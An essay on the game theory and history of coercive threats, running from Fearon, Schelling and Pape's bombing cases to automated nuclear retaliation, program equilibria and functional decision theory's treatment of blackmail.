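Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would cost each side 10. War is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70. Fearon argues that such divisions exist under very broad conditions. A good explanation of war therefore has to show why the two could not agree on one of these divisions beforehand. It is not enough to say that A expected to gain from war, or that no world government was there to stop it.

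Fearon's first answer is private information combined with a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose a war would cost B either 10 or 30, and only B knows which. B would accept a demand for up to 70 if the cost is 10, and up to 90 if it is 30. A thinks the higher cost is 60 per cent likely. If A demands 70, B will accept. If A demands 90, A gets 90 if B's cost is high and a war worth 50 to A if it is low, for an average of 74. A therefore demands 90 and accepts a 40 per cent chance of war. *The Causes of War*, a lecture outline, calls this the risk-return trade-off.

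If B's costs are low, it would like to tell A so. But B would make the same claim if its costs were high, because being believed would leave it with 30 instead of 10. A has no reason to trust the claim, and when B refuses, A has to carry out its threat of war.

After the refusal, A knows that B's costs are low, and A would rather settle for 70 than fight for 50. But if B expected A to reduce its demand after a refusal, B would refuse the first time even if its costs were high. So A's larger demand can succeed only if B believes that refusing it will lead to war.

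The second answer is that a state may be unable to commit itself to an agreement. Suppose the territory yields 100 a year for three years. A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war this year, but only a 0.2 chance from next year because B is growing stronger. The winner keeps all the remaining income, and a war still costs each side 10. War now is worth 170 to A and 110 to B, so both would do better with a deal that gave A 180 and B 120 over the three years.

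B can give A the whole 100 this year, but would still owe it 80 of the 200 to come. Once B is stronger, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 from a war, so it won't concede more than 50. A can therefore count on at most 150 from peace, and it attacks now because it expects 170 from war. Fearon concludes that rational states fight preventive wars because the state that is growing stronger can't commit to keeping a deal later. If it could, the change in power would not prevent a deal.

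He also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, such as which prince should sit on the Spanish throne. He finds this less convincing, because states can usually compensate the loser, link the dispute to another issue, or take turns. (He leaves aside wars begun by irrational leaders and by leaders who don't bear the costs themselves, though he thinks the latter are very important in practice.)

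### Sinking costs and tying hands

If words alone can't show whether a coercer is determined or bluffing, a determined one has to do something a bluffer wouldn't. In work published in 1994 and 1997, Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government sinks costs when it spends something it can't recover whatever happens, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it takes a step that will hurt it only if it backs down later.

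A target might face either of two coercers. Compliance is worth 10 to the first, which would fight for it, and only 1 to the second, which wouldn't. If mobilising reduces either coercer's payoff by 2, the first can gain by mobilising, but the second would end up with −1 even if the target gave in. A target that sees the mobilisation can infer that it is facing the first.

Spending money is a poor signal if the coercers value compliance equally and differ only in their attitude to punishing, because a bluffer would pay more to be believed than a coercer that would carry out its threat. In the numerical threat game, compliance is worth 1 to either coercer. One that gets 0.5 from punishing gains only another 0.5 by being believed. One that would get −9 from punishing would relent and get 0 if the target defied it, so it gains the full 1 by being believed.

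Tying hands avoids this problem because a coercer that carries out its threat never incurs the penalty. The usual example is an audience cost, the support that a leader loses at home by making a public threat and then backing down. An audience cost of 10, like the deposit of 10 described earlier, makes the coercer prefer to punish. An audience cost of 5 is too small to do that, but it still makes bluffing dangerous, because a bluffer who gains 1 from success and loses 5 from failure must succeed more than five times in six to gain on average.

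In a 1997 comparison, Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. A leader who sinks costs loses them even when the threat works, but remains free to retreat. In Fearon's 1994 model, audience costs grow as a public crisis goes on, and eventually neither side is willing to back down. He suggested that democratic governments might be better at sending such signals, because voters can punish a leader who retreats.

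Military preparations can send both kinds of signal at once. Slantchev notes in *Military Threats* that moving troops costs money and also improves the coercer's prospects in a war, which makes it more willing to fight. He finds that such threats can make war less likely than other coercive instruments would. But they are expensive, and a token force is not enough. A powerful state may have to mobilise far more force than the issue seems to justify, and if the expense looks too great, its leaders may decide that fighting is easier than coercing.

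### Crises as contests in risk

From the late 1980s, the American political scientist Robert Powell used games of incomplete information to analyse brinkmanship between nuclear powers. In his models, the states take turns choosing whether to give way or escalate, and each escalation raises the chance that the crisis will get out of control. Neither state knows how much risk the other will accept.

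A single turn shows how a state might reason. Suppose winning is worth 1, giving way is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −4 to one state and −9 to the other. The first could accept a 20 per cent risk of disaster to be sure of winning, and the second only 10 per cent. Each step up adds a 5 per cent risk. If disaster is avoided, the opponent gives way with probability *w*, and otherwise the state that escalated gives way on its next turn. For the first state, escalating is worth

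0.95 × *w* − 0.05 × 4,

so it should escalate if *w* is above about 21 per cent. The second state has more to lose and needs a *w* above about 47 per cent.

The more determined state can therefore lose, as Powell also found. If it sees only a 15 per cent chance that its opponent will back down, it backs down itself, while the less determined state may press on because it sees a 60 per cent chance that the other will back down. In these contests a threat can be carried out without either side choosing war, though both chose to risk it.

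### Repeated demands and restraint

Reputation models explain how a coercer can convince others that it will punish refusal. The target also has to believe that complying will end the matter. A blackmailer who keeps a copy of a damaging photograph, for example, can always ask for more money.

In the numerical threat game, the target loses 1 by complying and 5 by being punished, compared with refusing and going unpunished. If it is certain that refusal will be punished, it should give in to a single demand. But if it expects six such demands, it would lose 6 by complying with all of them, so it does better to refuse the first and be punished. If punishment is only 50 per cent likely, expecting three demands is enough to make it refuse.

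Blackmail also fails if both sides know which demand will be the last. If the blackmailer would gain by publishing the photograph, he will publish it after the last payment, so the victim has no reason to make that payment. Expecting this refusal, the blackmailer has no reason to hold back after the second-to-last payment, so the victim has no reason to make that one either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier payment. If the blackmailer would lose by publishing, the victim can refuse from the start. Either way the blackmailer collects nothing, however many rounds there are, as in Selten's example of the twenty towns. If there is no known last demand, the blackmailer may have a reason to hold back, since publishing would stop the payments, but the victim then knows that the photograph is safe only while he keeps paying.

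Myerson (2018) argues in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* that the deterrent value of a punishment is proportional to the probability that it follows a provocation minus the probability that it would have come anyway. In the threat game, let π be the chance of punishment after a refusal and σ the chance of punishment after compliance, and suppose that punishment always takes 5 from the target. Complying is worth −5σ and refusing is worth 1 − 5π, so the target complies if π − σ is above 0.2. If a coercer would punish 90 per cent of refusals but the target also expects punishment 75 per cent of the time after complying, the difference is only 0.15 and the target refuses.

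A reputation for enjoying a fight can therefore harm a coercer. The strong chain store's reputation helped it because it could not attack a competitor who stayed out. A government that seems to like war may frighten its opponents into resisting, since it could attack them even after they comply. Myerson points out that a government making a threat does not want its opponents to think that appeasing it will only encourage further demands, as people often say of appeasement, because complying would be appeasing it.

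He also rejects the idea that unpredictability deters. A government may need to hide the time and place of a military strike, but its opponents should know as precisely as possible what will trigger punishment and how severe it will be. Vague belligerence mainly alarms allies, who may start looking for protection elsewhere.

Myerson thinks weak states usually have more trouble convincing others of their resolve, because war is so dangerous for them, while very strong states have more trouble convincing others of their restraint. Opponents of a very strong state can easily believe that it would fight, but may doubt that it would stop at the first concession. He therefore argues that a reputation for obeying international rules on the use of force may be most valuable to the most powerful country.

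Someone has to judge whether a state deserves such a reputation. Opponents have reasons to misstate their opinions, so Myerson would rely on allies and especially on neutral observers, who can criticise a state that breaks its word and defend one that keeps it. Voters tend to reward their leaders for resolve more than for restraint. Myerson suspects that voters trust their own leaders and so overlook how little opponents trust those leaders.

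## What the record of real threats shows, 1965 to the present

In February 1965, the United States began a bombing campaign to make North Vietnam stop supporting the communist insurgency in South Vietnam. The first strikes were reprisals for insurgent attacks on American bases. By 2 March the campaign had become Operation Rolling Thunder, which lasted until November 1968. Its planners wanted to hurt North Vietnam a little and frighten it with the threat of much more, so the campaign became the best-known test of Schelling's ideas about compellence.

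### What the United States threatened and demanded

Pape (1996), in *Bombing to Win*, calls the civilian advisers' plan a "lenient Schelling strategy". The advisers thought North Vietnam's leaders would give up the war in the South to save their country's small industrial base. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told President Johnson that the pressure came from the credible threat of future destruction, not from the current level of bombing. Strikes would therefore begin in the south of North Vietnam and move towards the factories in visible steps. At a conference in Honolulu in April, officials agreed that it was important not to "kill the hostage" by destroying the valuable targets around Hanoi.

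The demand was much less carefully designed. *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins*, part of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, compares the American terms to a cease-and-desist order and concludes that Hanoi would have seen them as a demand for surrender. Hanoi also thought it was winning. Its side controlled more than half of South Vietnam, and the government in Saigon was close to collapse. In April, Johnson offered talks without preconditions and a billion-dollar development scheme for the Mekong region. The North Vietnamese premier dismissed this as a carrot to go with the stick. When Johnson paused the bombing in May, North Vietnam's ambassador in Moscow refused to accept the message explaining why.

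The planners had little confidence in the threat. One official assessment gave the bombing only "some faint hope" of improving the situation. According to the Pentagon Papers, the bombing seemed to stiffen Hanoi's resolve.

### Why the bombing failed

The Air Force's leaders complained that the campaign was too gradual. They had wanted to shock Hanoi by destroying the industrial targets quickly. But the bombing became much heavier, from 63,000 tons in 1965 to 226,000 in 1967, and Pape finds that the administration tried three strategies in turn. It threatened industry in 1965, attacked supply routes and fuel stores until early 1967, and then destroyed most of the industry it had been threatening. None of these made Hanoi concede. A sudden, massive attack in 1965 might have had a different effect, but the results of 1967 give little reason to think so.

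The attacks on supplies failed because the insurgents needed so few that bombing could not stop the flow. *The Limits of Airpower or the Limits of Strategy* (Clodfelter, 2015) reports that the communist forces in the South numbered about 300,000 in August 1967 but fought on average only one day a month. They needed 34 tons of supplies a day from outside South Vietnam, less than 1 per cent of what the North imported.

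The threat to industry failed for a different reason. A target has a critical risk only if punishment would be worse for it than compliance. If Hanoi preferred losing its factories to abandoning the South, even certain punishment could not make it comply. American planners regarded their aims as limited and seem to have assumed that Hanoi saw them the same way. Biddle observes that North Vietnam eventually coerced the United States by making victory require more sacrifice than Americans would accept.

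### How far Schelling was to blame

John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense and one of the architects of the bombing, was Schelling's friend and protégé. Gavin (2026) argues in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that Schelling's ideas reached the Johnson administration through McNaughton's plans and helped to inspire one of the most tragic operations in American military history. The journalist Fred Kaplan goes further in an article excerpted by History News Network as *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War*, giving Schelling a "crucial role" in formulating the strategy. Kaplan also reports that Schelling and McNaughton discussed the problem for more than an hour without finding a plausible answer to the most basic questions.

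Schelling denied that his theories directly influenced American policy. According to an essay in Military Strategy Magazine, the extent of his involvement remains unclear, and his biographer, Robert Dodge, vigorously disputes Kaplan's account.

Jervis (2016), a political scientist whose early career Schelling had supported, offers the main defence in his memoir *Thomas C. Schelling*. He argues that Johnson limited the bombing chiefly because he feared Chinese intervention and hostile opinion abroad. Declassified records also show that Johnson lacked confidence in victory, and that what confidence he had came from the cruder belief that the United States was stronger. Clodfelter gives similar reasons and adds that Johnson wanted to protect his domestic programmes. On this evidence, Johnson would probably have bombed gradually even if Schelling had never written anything.

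The theory did give officials a respectable argument for doing so. In September 1965, the Air Force chief of staff, John McConnell, told an audience in Dallas that American objectives in Vietnam were not military. He called the goal "strategic persuasion," a phrase used in the title of Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Folly of "Strategic Persuasion"* (2011).

Rolling Thunder also broke several of the rules Schelling set out in *Arms and Influence* the following year. The demand had no deadline and no clear limit, and Hanoi had little reason to think the pressure would end if it made a first concession. But blaming the officials for applying the theory badly makes the theory hard to test, because almost any failed threat will turn out to have broken one of the rules. Schelling later explained the failure by saying that the Viet Cong, the insurgents in the South, "weren't rational". A simpler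 explanation is that they were willing to suffer more than he had expected, and officials in 1965 could not have used his theory to find that out beforehand.

### Pape's forty cases

Pape set out to explain why some targets of bombing give in and others don't. (He uses "coercion" for what Schelling called compellence.) He treats the target's decision as a comparison:

R = B × p(B) − C × p(C).

R is the value of continuing to resist, B is what the target hopes to keep or win, and C is the harm it expects from resisting. B and C are each weighted by their probability, and the target concedes if R falls below zero.

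Suppose winning is worth 100 to the target, its chance of winning is 60 per cent, and the bombing is certain to do harm worth 20. R is 60 − 20 = 40, so the target fights on. If the coercer doubles the harm to 40, R falls to 20 and the target still fights. If the coercer leaves the harm at 20 but cuts the target's chance of winning to 10 per cent, R is −10 and the target concedes. Punishment works by raising the harm, while denial lowers the target's expected gain from fighting. Pape argues that in conventional wars over important stakes, coercers can usually lower the expected gain enough to matter but can't raise the harm enough. Governments that care strongly about the stakes will let their people suffer, and the people seldom manage to stop them.

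He tested this on every strategic air campaign he could find that met his conditions, from Germany's attacks on Britain in 1917 to the Gulf War of 1991. He divided the thirty-three campaigns into forty cases because circumstances changed during some of them. He rated how vulnerable the target's civilians and armed forces were, and counted a case as a success if the target met the demands before its final defeat. A "high" rating meant, for civilians, that at least 1 per cent of the population might die and, for the armed forces, that the target could no longer be sure of holding or taking the disputed territory, even with extra effort.

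| Successes in Pape's cases | Armed forces highly vulnerable | Armed forces less vulnerable | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians highly vulnerable | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 16 |
| Civilians less vulnerable | 8 of 9 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 24 |
| All | 14 of 17 | 2 of 23 | 16 of 40 |

Coercion succeeded in 82 per cent of the cases where the target's forces were highly vulnerable and in 9 per cent of the others. The vulnerability of civilians made much less difference, and none once Pape excluded four cases involving nuclear threats. His theory matched the outcome in thirty-seven of the forty cases, but two of those matches depended on a separate rule that civilian vulnerability decides nuclear disputes. Military vulnerability alone still matched the outcome in thirty-five.

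### What denial meant in practice

The table doesn't show that bombing achieved the denial. Two of Pape's successes are Poland in 1939 and the Netherlands in 1940, which German armies were overrunning at the time. He acknowledges that other instruments were also used in many cases. Biddle's main criticism is that Pape did not closely examine how land power contributes to denial, so his analysis is incomplete. If a target surrenders because an army is about to defeat it, coercion has spared both sides the last battles, but it is close to brute force.

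Pape also assigned the ratings himself, knowing how each case had ended. An army that has given in looks vulnerable in retrospect, and this may have influenced whether he rated a danger "medium" or "high". The forty cases aren't fully independent, since Japan, Korea and North Vietnam each appear twice.

In 1972, President Nixon bombed North Vietnam again, and this time Hanoi signed an agreement. Pape argues that the rival explanations can't account for the change. American resolve had if anything declined since 1968, the interests at stake were the same, and the North's civilians were less exposed to bombing than before. He attributes the change to the North's new way of fighting. Its offensive that spring used more than 100,000 troops with tanks and heavy artillery, which needed so much fuel and ammunition that air attacks on their supplies could now stop them.

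Clodfelter agrees about the supplies but describes other changes too. Nixon wanted much less than Johnson had. He would settle for the return of American prisoners and a "decent interval" before any communist victory. China and the Soviet Union, each hoping for better relations with Washington, had also left him free to act. Because the threat became more effective, the demand became smaller and Hanoi lost some of its allies' protection at about the same time, the comparison can't show which change led Hanoi to concede. South Vietnam was communist by the middle of 1975, so the concession had delayed Hanoi's victory by a couple of years.

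Pape's choice of cases limits the result further. He left out cases with trivial demands, such as Britain's bombing of Quteibi tribesmen in Aden in 1934 over a fine of five hundred dollars and the surrender of some criminals. Punishment may work better when so little is at stake. He also left out threats too vague for the target to recognise, which he concedes may make strategies that rely on risk look more effective than they are.

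Most of his successes came after bombing had begun, so a threat can still work after the coercer has carried out part of it. The target gave in to avoid more bombing, or because the bombing had already ruined its chances. Schelling expected this pattern in compellence. It still matters whether the early harm strengthens the threat of more. In North Vietnam in 1967 it added very little, and once the United States had destroyed the factories, it could no longer threaten to destroy them.

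### Whether nuclear threats work better

All four of Pape's nuclear cases are successes: Japan in August 1945, Korea in 1953, the Suez crisis of 1956 and Cuba in 1962. He concludes that nuclear weapons can do what conventional punishment can't, because the harm they threaten is practically unlimited.

Four cases are few, and these four are hard to interpret. In Japan and Cuba, Pape also rates the target's armed forces as very highly vulnerable, so denial would explain the outcome equally well. In Cuba, the Soviets also won a concession, as Kennedy privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Of the other two cases, Korea and Suez, Pape treats Suez as a Soviet nuclear threat that made Britain and France withdraw. Biddle credits the withdrawal to President Eisenhower's economic and diplomatic pressure on his allies. If she is right, the case for nuclear coercion in Pape's data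 depends on Korea alone.

Schelling made his own proposal for using nuclear weapons coercively in a paper on the Berlin crisis, which President Kennedy read in July 1961. The paper advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons there, it should choose targets for the message the strikes would send to Moscow, and that success would depend on how well it managed the level of risk. Gavin calls the memo unsettling and doubts that the Soviets would have understood a nuclear explosion on their territory as a bargaining move. Paul Nitze, an American defence official at the time, later objected that if one side used three weapons, the other might use six and the first would reply with twelve, until someone decided to strike first with everything. No government has tried Schelling's proposal, so the record doesn't show whether Nitze was right.

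### Whether backing down invites challenges

The United States continued the war even though the bombing wasn't working, partly because its leaders feared losing credibility elsewhere. Jervis recalls speeches in which Johnson and Nixon warned that neither allies nor adversaries would trust American promises and threats if the country abandoned the war. Reputation models show that protecting credibility can be a good reason to carry out a threat even when doing so hurts the state that made it, but only if other governments judge a state by what it did last time.

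The American political scientist Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders judge a threat by whether the state making it has the power to carry it out now and enough at stake to do so, and that the state's behavior in earlier crises counts for little. The Berlin crises fit this view. Nikita Khrushchev first threatened the Western position in the city in 1958 and did not follow through. When he renewed the threat at his 1961 summit with John F. Kennedy, Kennedy took it very seriously and was willing to make serious concessions, according to Robert Jervis.

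By contrast, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found in 2015 that states that had backed down were more likely to face challenges later.

Both findings could be true, because they concern different moments. Press asks how leaders assess a threat once a crisis has begun, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo ask who gets challenged in the first place. If a reputation for firmness keeps most challengers away, the remaining challengers are those who were not impressed by it, and they will naturally talk about other things. The statistical finding is also open to question, because a state may back down when it is weak or doesn't care much about the issue, and the same weakness or indifference may attract the next challenger. If so, the earlier retreat would not have caused the later challenge, and standing firm would not have prevented it. Researchers can adjust for military strength and other measurable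 factors, but it is much harder to adjust for resolve, which is what challengers are trying to guess.

A government that carries out a failed threat takes a certain and immediate loss. Any benefit would come from the effect on its reputation in future disputes, but that effect may be small and those disputes may never happen.

### Empty threats at home

A similar doubt applies to audience costs, the political damage that a leader is supposed to suffer at home for backing down. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that this damage is usually small. Leaders seldom make threats clear enough to commit themselves, and voters tend to care more about whether they like the policy than whether it matches an earlier statement.

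A target can learn less from a public threat when the audience cost is smaller. With the audience cost of 5 used earlier, bluffing was worthwhile only if it would succeed more than five times in six. With an audience cost of 0.25, it is worthwhile if it would succeed more than one time in five. Many more leaders would then bluff, and a sensible target would give their threats less weight.

Jervis raises a related doubt about Schelling's tactic of commitment in general. It requires decision-makers to give up options they naturally want to keep open. Examples of its use are easy to find, but he knew of no systematic research on how common they are. He also suspected that some officials used the tactic because they had read Schelling, in which case the theory had partly created its own evidence.

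### Why targets resist stronger states

Powerful states can easily show that they could hurt a weaker one, yet the weaker state often refuses to comply. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, whose review of five empirical studies puts the success rate of compellence at only about 35 per cent.

Part of the explanation is that giving in to a threat can damage a state's reputation. A state that withdraws its army after an ultimatum has submitted in public and may expect more ultimatums, whereas a state that has been deterred can claim it never meant to attack. Todd Sechser argued in 2010 that this concern works against strong coercers in particular, because they can most easily make further demands. In Downes's summary, coercers underestimate how much targets care about their reputations and so offer them too little compensation.

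The numerical threat game shows why this is a waste. In that game, a target facing certain punishment complies because 0 is better than −4. If giving in also damages its reputation by 4.5, complying is worth −4.5 and the target prefers the punishment. If the coercer added a side payment of 0.6, complying would be worth −3.9 and the target would accept. The coercer would keep 0.4 of its gain of 1 and would not have to punish anyone. A larger threat would also work in the game, but it would not reassure a target that expects further demands.

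In 2024, Reid Pauly called the underlying problem an assurance dilemma, in which the steps that make a threat believable can make the promise of restraint less believable. A coercer that has sent its fleet, passed sanctions and told its voters that the enemy can't be trusted has shown that it is ready to hurt the target, but has also given the target reason to expect harm even if it complies. Hanoi faced something like this in 1965, since the Americans could extend the bombing schedule as they liked. The theory of coercion had always required assurance, but much of the practical effort has gone into making threats.

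### Threats that leave no record

The 35 per cent success rate covers only the threats that researchers can find, so it is weaker evidence against making threats than it seems. They may never notice a threat that works quietly. If an ambassador drops a hint and the other government changes its plans, there is no crisis to study.

Suppose a strong state and a weak state each make a hundred demands. The strong state gets its way eighty times with a private hint. The other twenty targets are unusually stubborn, so it threatens them publicly, and four give in. The weak state gets its way forty times with a private hint. It publicly threatens the other sixty targets, and eighteen give in.

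| | Strong state | Weak state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands made | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Met after a private hint | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Public threats | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Public threats that succeed | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| Success rate in the public record | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Success rate for all demands | 84% | 58% | 71% |

A researcher who saw only the public threats would conclude that threats usually fail and that weak states coerce better than strong ones, although in this example the strong state gets its way far more often. Comparisons between kinds of coercer, such as nuclear and non-nuclear states, can be wrong for the same reason.

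Selection can also make the success rate look too high, because governments drop some demands that they expect to be refused. Pape doubts that governments are so careful. He thinks that leaders very often overestimate their chances, and that states have almost never passed up coercion that would probably have worked.

No one can correct the figures by counting the quiet successes, because it is rarely possible to tell why a government did nothing. Henry Kissinger, quoted in Military Strategy Magazine, remarked that deterrence can be tested only "by events that do not take place". The 120 targets that gave way after a hint might have been afraid, or might never have cared about the issue. If none of them was afraid, coercion achieved only the 22 public successes. Even well-documented cases leave room for doubt. Biddle, following two earlier authors, thinks the possibility of a ground invasion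 helped persuade Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president, to accept NATO's demands over Kosovo in 1999, but the essay in Military Strategy Magazine describes his reasons as still unclear.

The low success rate is most useful to a government whose private warnings have already failed, because it now faces the kind of stubborn target found in most of the recorded cases. The rate is much less useful to a government that has not yet had to make its threat in public.

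## Machines that hold commitments and targets that refuse, 2004 to the present

A machine that automatically punishes every refusal can make a threat believable, because it carries out the punishment even if its owner no longer wants it to. The American strategist Herman Kahn described the extreme case in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), an imaginary doomsday machine that would destroy all human life if its sensors detected a nuclear attack on its owner. Kahn thought it would frighten an enemy very effectively, but he rejected it because nobody could control it.

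The enemy also has to know about the machine. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet government has switched on a doomsday machine but hasn't yet announced it, so it deters nobody.

The real Soviet system, called Dead Hand or Perimeter, was only partly automatic. According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. This guarded against a first strike that killed everyone able to order retaliation, but the officer still might not want to retaliate.

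### Accidents with nobody to stop them

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an incoming American strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning on, but a fully automatic system would have had nobody to make that judgment.

Schelling's model of accidental punishment suggests roughly how reliable such a machine has to be. In the numerical game, a machine that punishes every refusal is worth having only if the chance that it punishes a target that has complied is below 10 per cent. If the punishment reduces the coercer's payoff to −1,000, that chance has to be below about 0.1 per cent. A permanent system also has to avoid false alarms for as long as it is switched on. With a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in fifty years is about 39 per cent.

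Designers would struggle to show that a nuclear system met such a standard because they have almost no data from real nuclear wars to test it on. Schwartz and Horowitz also mention VRYAN, a Soviet program for estimating the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it mainly information that confirmed their suspicions, and its results contributed to a war scare in 1983.

An override would let the owner stop a false alarm, but it would also let the owner relent after a real refusal, and the target would know this. Making the machine impossible to stop makes the threat credible again, but then no one can correct its errors. The owner also has to keep the enemy from switching it off. In war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with officers, officials and academics, many players who were able to hack their opponent's nuclear command system did so.

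### Whether automated threats are more convincing

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030, and that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read that he had explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version Putin would make the final decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. In both, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the order was real.

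The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the general public. After the ambiguous warning, 35 per cent thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. This rose to 56 per cent after an explicit threat, while support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Each participant read either an automated or a non-automated form of the explicit threat. Those who read the automated form put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and 20 per cent of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 per cent of the other group. They also rated an accidental launch over 13 points more likely.

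The wording may have exaggerated the difference, because participants read that a computer "rather than Putin" would decide. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out this phrase. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament read both forms of the explicit threat in random order.

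| MPs' average answers | Ambiguous warning | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs thought the automated threat was hardly more likely to end in nuclear use than the non-automated one, yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology, or may have thought that backing down to a machine would be easier to explain to voters. Either way, the usual argument for automation, that it makes punishment seem more certain, doesn't explain the MPs' answers. The experiments also gave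 the coercer a large advantage by telling participants that the system was real and switched on. A government would have to prove this to a suspicious enemy, and the proof might help the enemy disable the system.

### Programs that read each other's code

If a target can inspect the machine's instructions, it doesn't have to take anyone's word for what the machine will do. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of program equilibrium, in which players submit computer programs instead of choosing actions. Each program receives the other's source code and then outputs an action. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) writes player *i*'s payoff as

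*u*ᵢ(prog₁(prog₂), prog₂(prog₁)),

which means running each program on the other's code and looking up the payoff from the two resulting actions. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If each player submits the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", both cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds this program in four separate works, the earliest from 1984.

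This arrangement is fragile because one extra space in the code causes defection. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies programs that simulate each other instead of comparing text. A simple one cooperates with a small fixed probability and otherwise copies what the other program does in a simulation. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. At 5 per cent, the chain of simulations ends after about twenty steps on average. This method also works on programs that are hard to interpret, which matters for AI agents whose code other agents may be able to obtain.

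In the threat game, the coercer might submit one of three programs and the target one of two. Each cell below gives the coercer's payoff and then the target's.

| Coercer's program | Target complies only if refusing would bring punishment | Target always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Punish every refusal | 1, 0 | −9, −4 |
| Never punish | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Punish refusals, except by a target that always refuses | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

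A coercer that submits the program "punish every refusal" makes its threat believable without posting a deposit or burning a bridge. The target's program reads this instruction and complies. Neither side can gain by changing its program, so this is a program equilibrium. But "never punish" and "always refuse" are also an equilibrium. A coercer that reads "always refuse" can see that it would only lose 9 by making a threat, so it doesn't make one.

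The third program avoids pointless punishment by sparing a target whose program is "always refuse". This rewards the target for switching to that program, which gets it 1 instead of 0. The side whose program ignores the other's has the advantage, unless both programs ignore each other, in which case the coercer gets −9 and the target −4.

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) summarises the general result that program equilibria can produce any individually rational outcome, meaning one in which each player gets at least what it could secure for itself. Here each side can secure 0, the coercer by never punishing and the target by complying. Successful coercion and successful refusal both meet this condition, so readable code can make either commitment believable but can't determine which side gets its way.

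The published code must also be the code that runs, and its owner must be unable to replace it afterwards. Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain such as Ethereum, come close to meeting these conditions and can inspect one another's code. A government can publish a program much more easily than it can prove that the program controls its missiles.

### The agent that never pays

A target can also adopt a policy of refusing threats without publishing a program. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) considered a blackmailer who can predict how a victim will respond and makes the threat only if the victim would pay. They concluded that an agent should choose the best policy for responding to whatever it might observe, rather than the best act after each observation. They acknowledged a debt to Gauthier, who had used a similar idea to ask when a coercer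 should carry out a threat.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) developed this approach in *Functional Decision Theory* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act that will cause the best results. Under evidential decision theory, it chooses the act it would most like to learn it had performed. Under functional decision theory, it treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure and chooses the output that would lead to the best results. If someone has predicted the agent's choice by modelling that procedure, a different output would have meant a different prediction.

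Their example is "mechanical blackmail". A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She can predict perfectly whether the victim will pay, and she starts the program only if he will, because she doesn't want to expose herself.

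Once the victim has received the letter, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend paying, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she targets people who follow those theories. A victim who follows functional decision theory instead compares being someone who pays, and so loses $1,000, with being someone who refuses. He chooses to refuse, because a blackmailer who predicts refusal doesn't send the letter.

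The blackmailer in this example has solved the coercer's usual problem of making a threat credible, because hers will be carried out automatically. She still gains nothing by threatening a victim who she knows won't pay.

### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

Suppose the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability *e*. A payer always loses $1,000. A refuser loses $1,000,000 × *e* on average, so refusing is the better policy only if *e* is below 0.1 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. At an error rate of 0.09 per cent, a refuser loses $900 on average, and the agent refuses even with the letter in his hand. If the blackmailer makes mistakes more often than once in a thousand cases, he pays. (The paper gives 0.011 per cent as a rate at which he would pay. This seems to be a slip for 0.11, because at 0.011 per cent refusing would cost him only $110 on average.)

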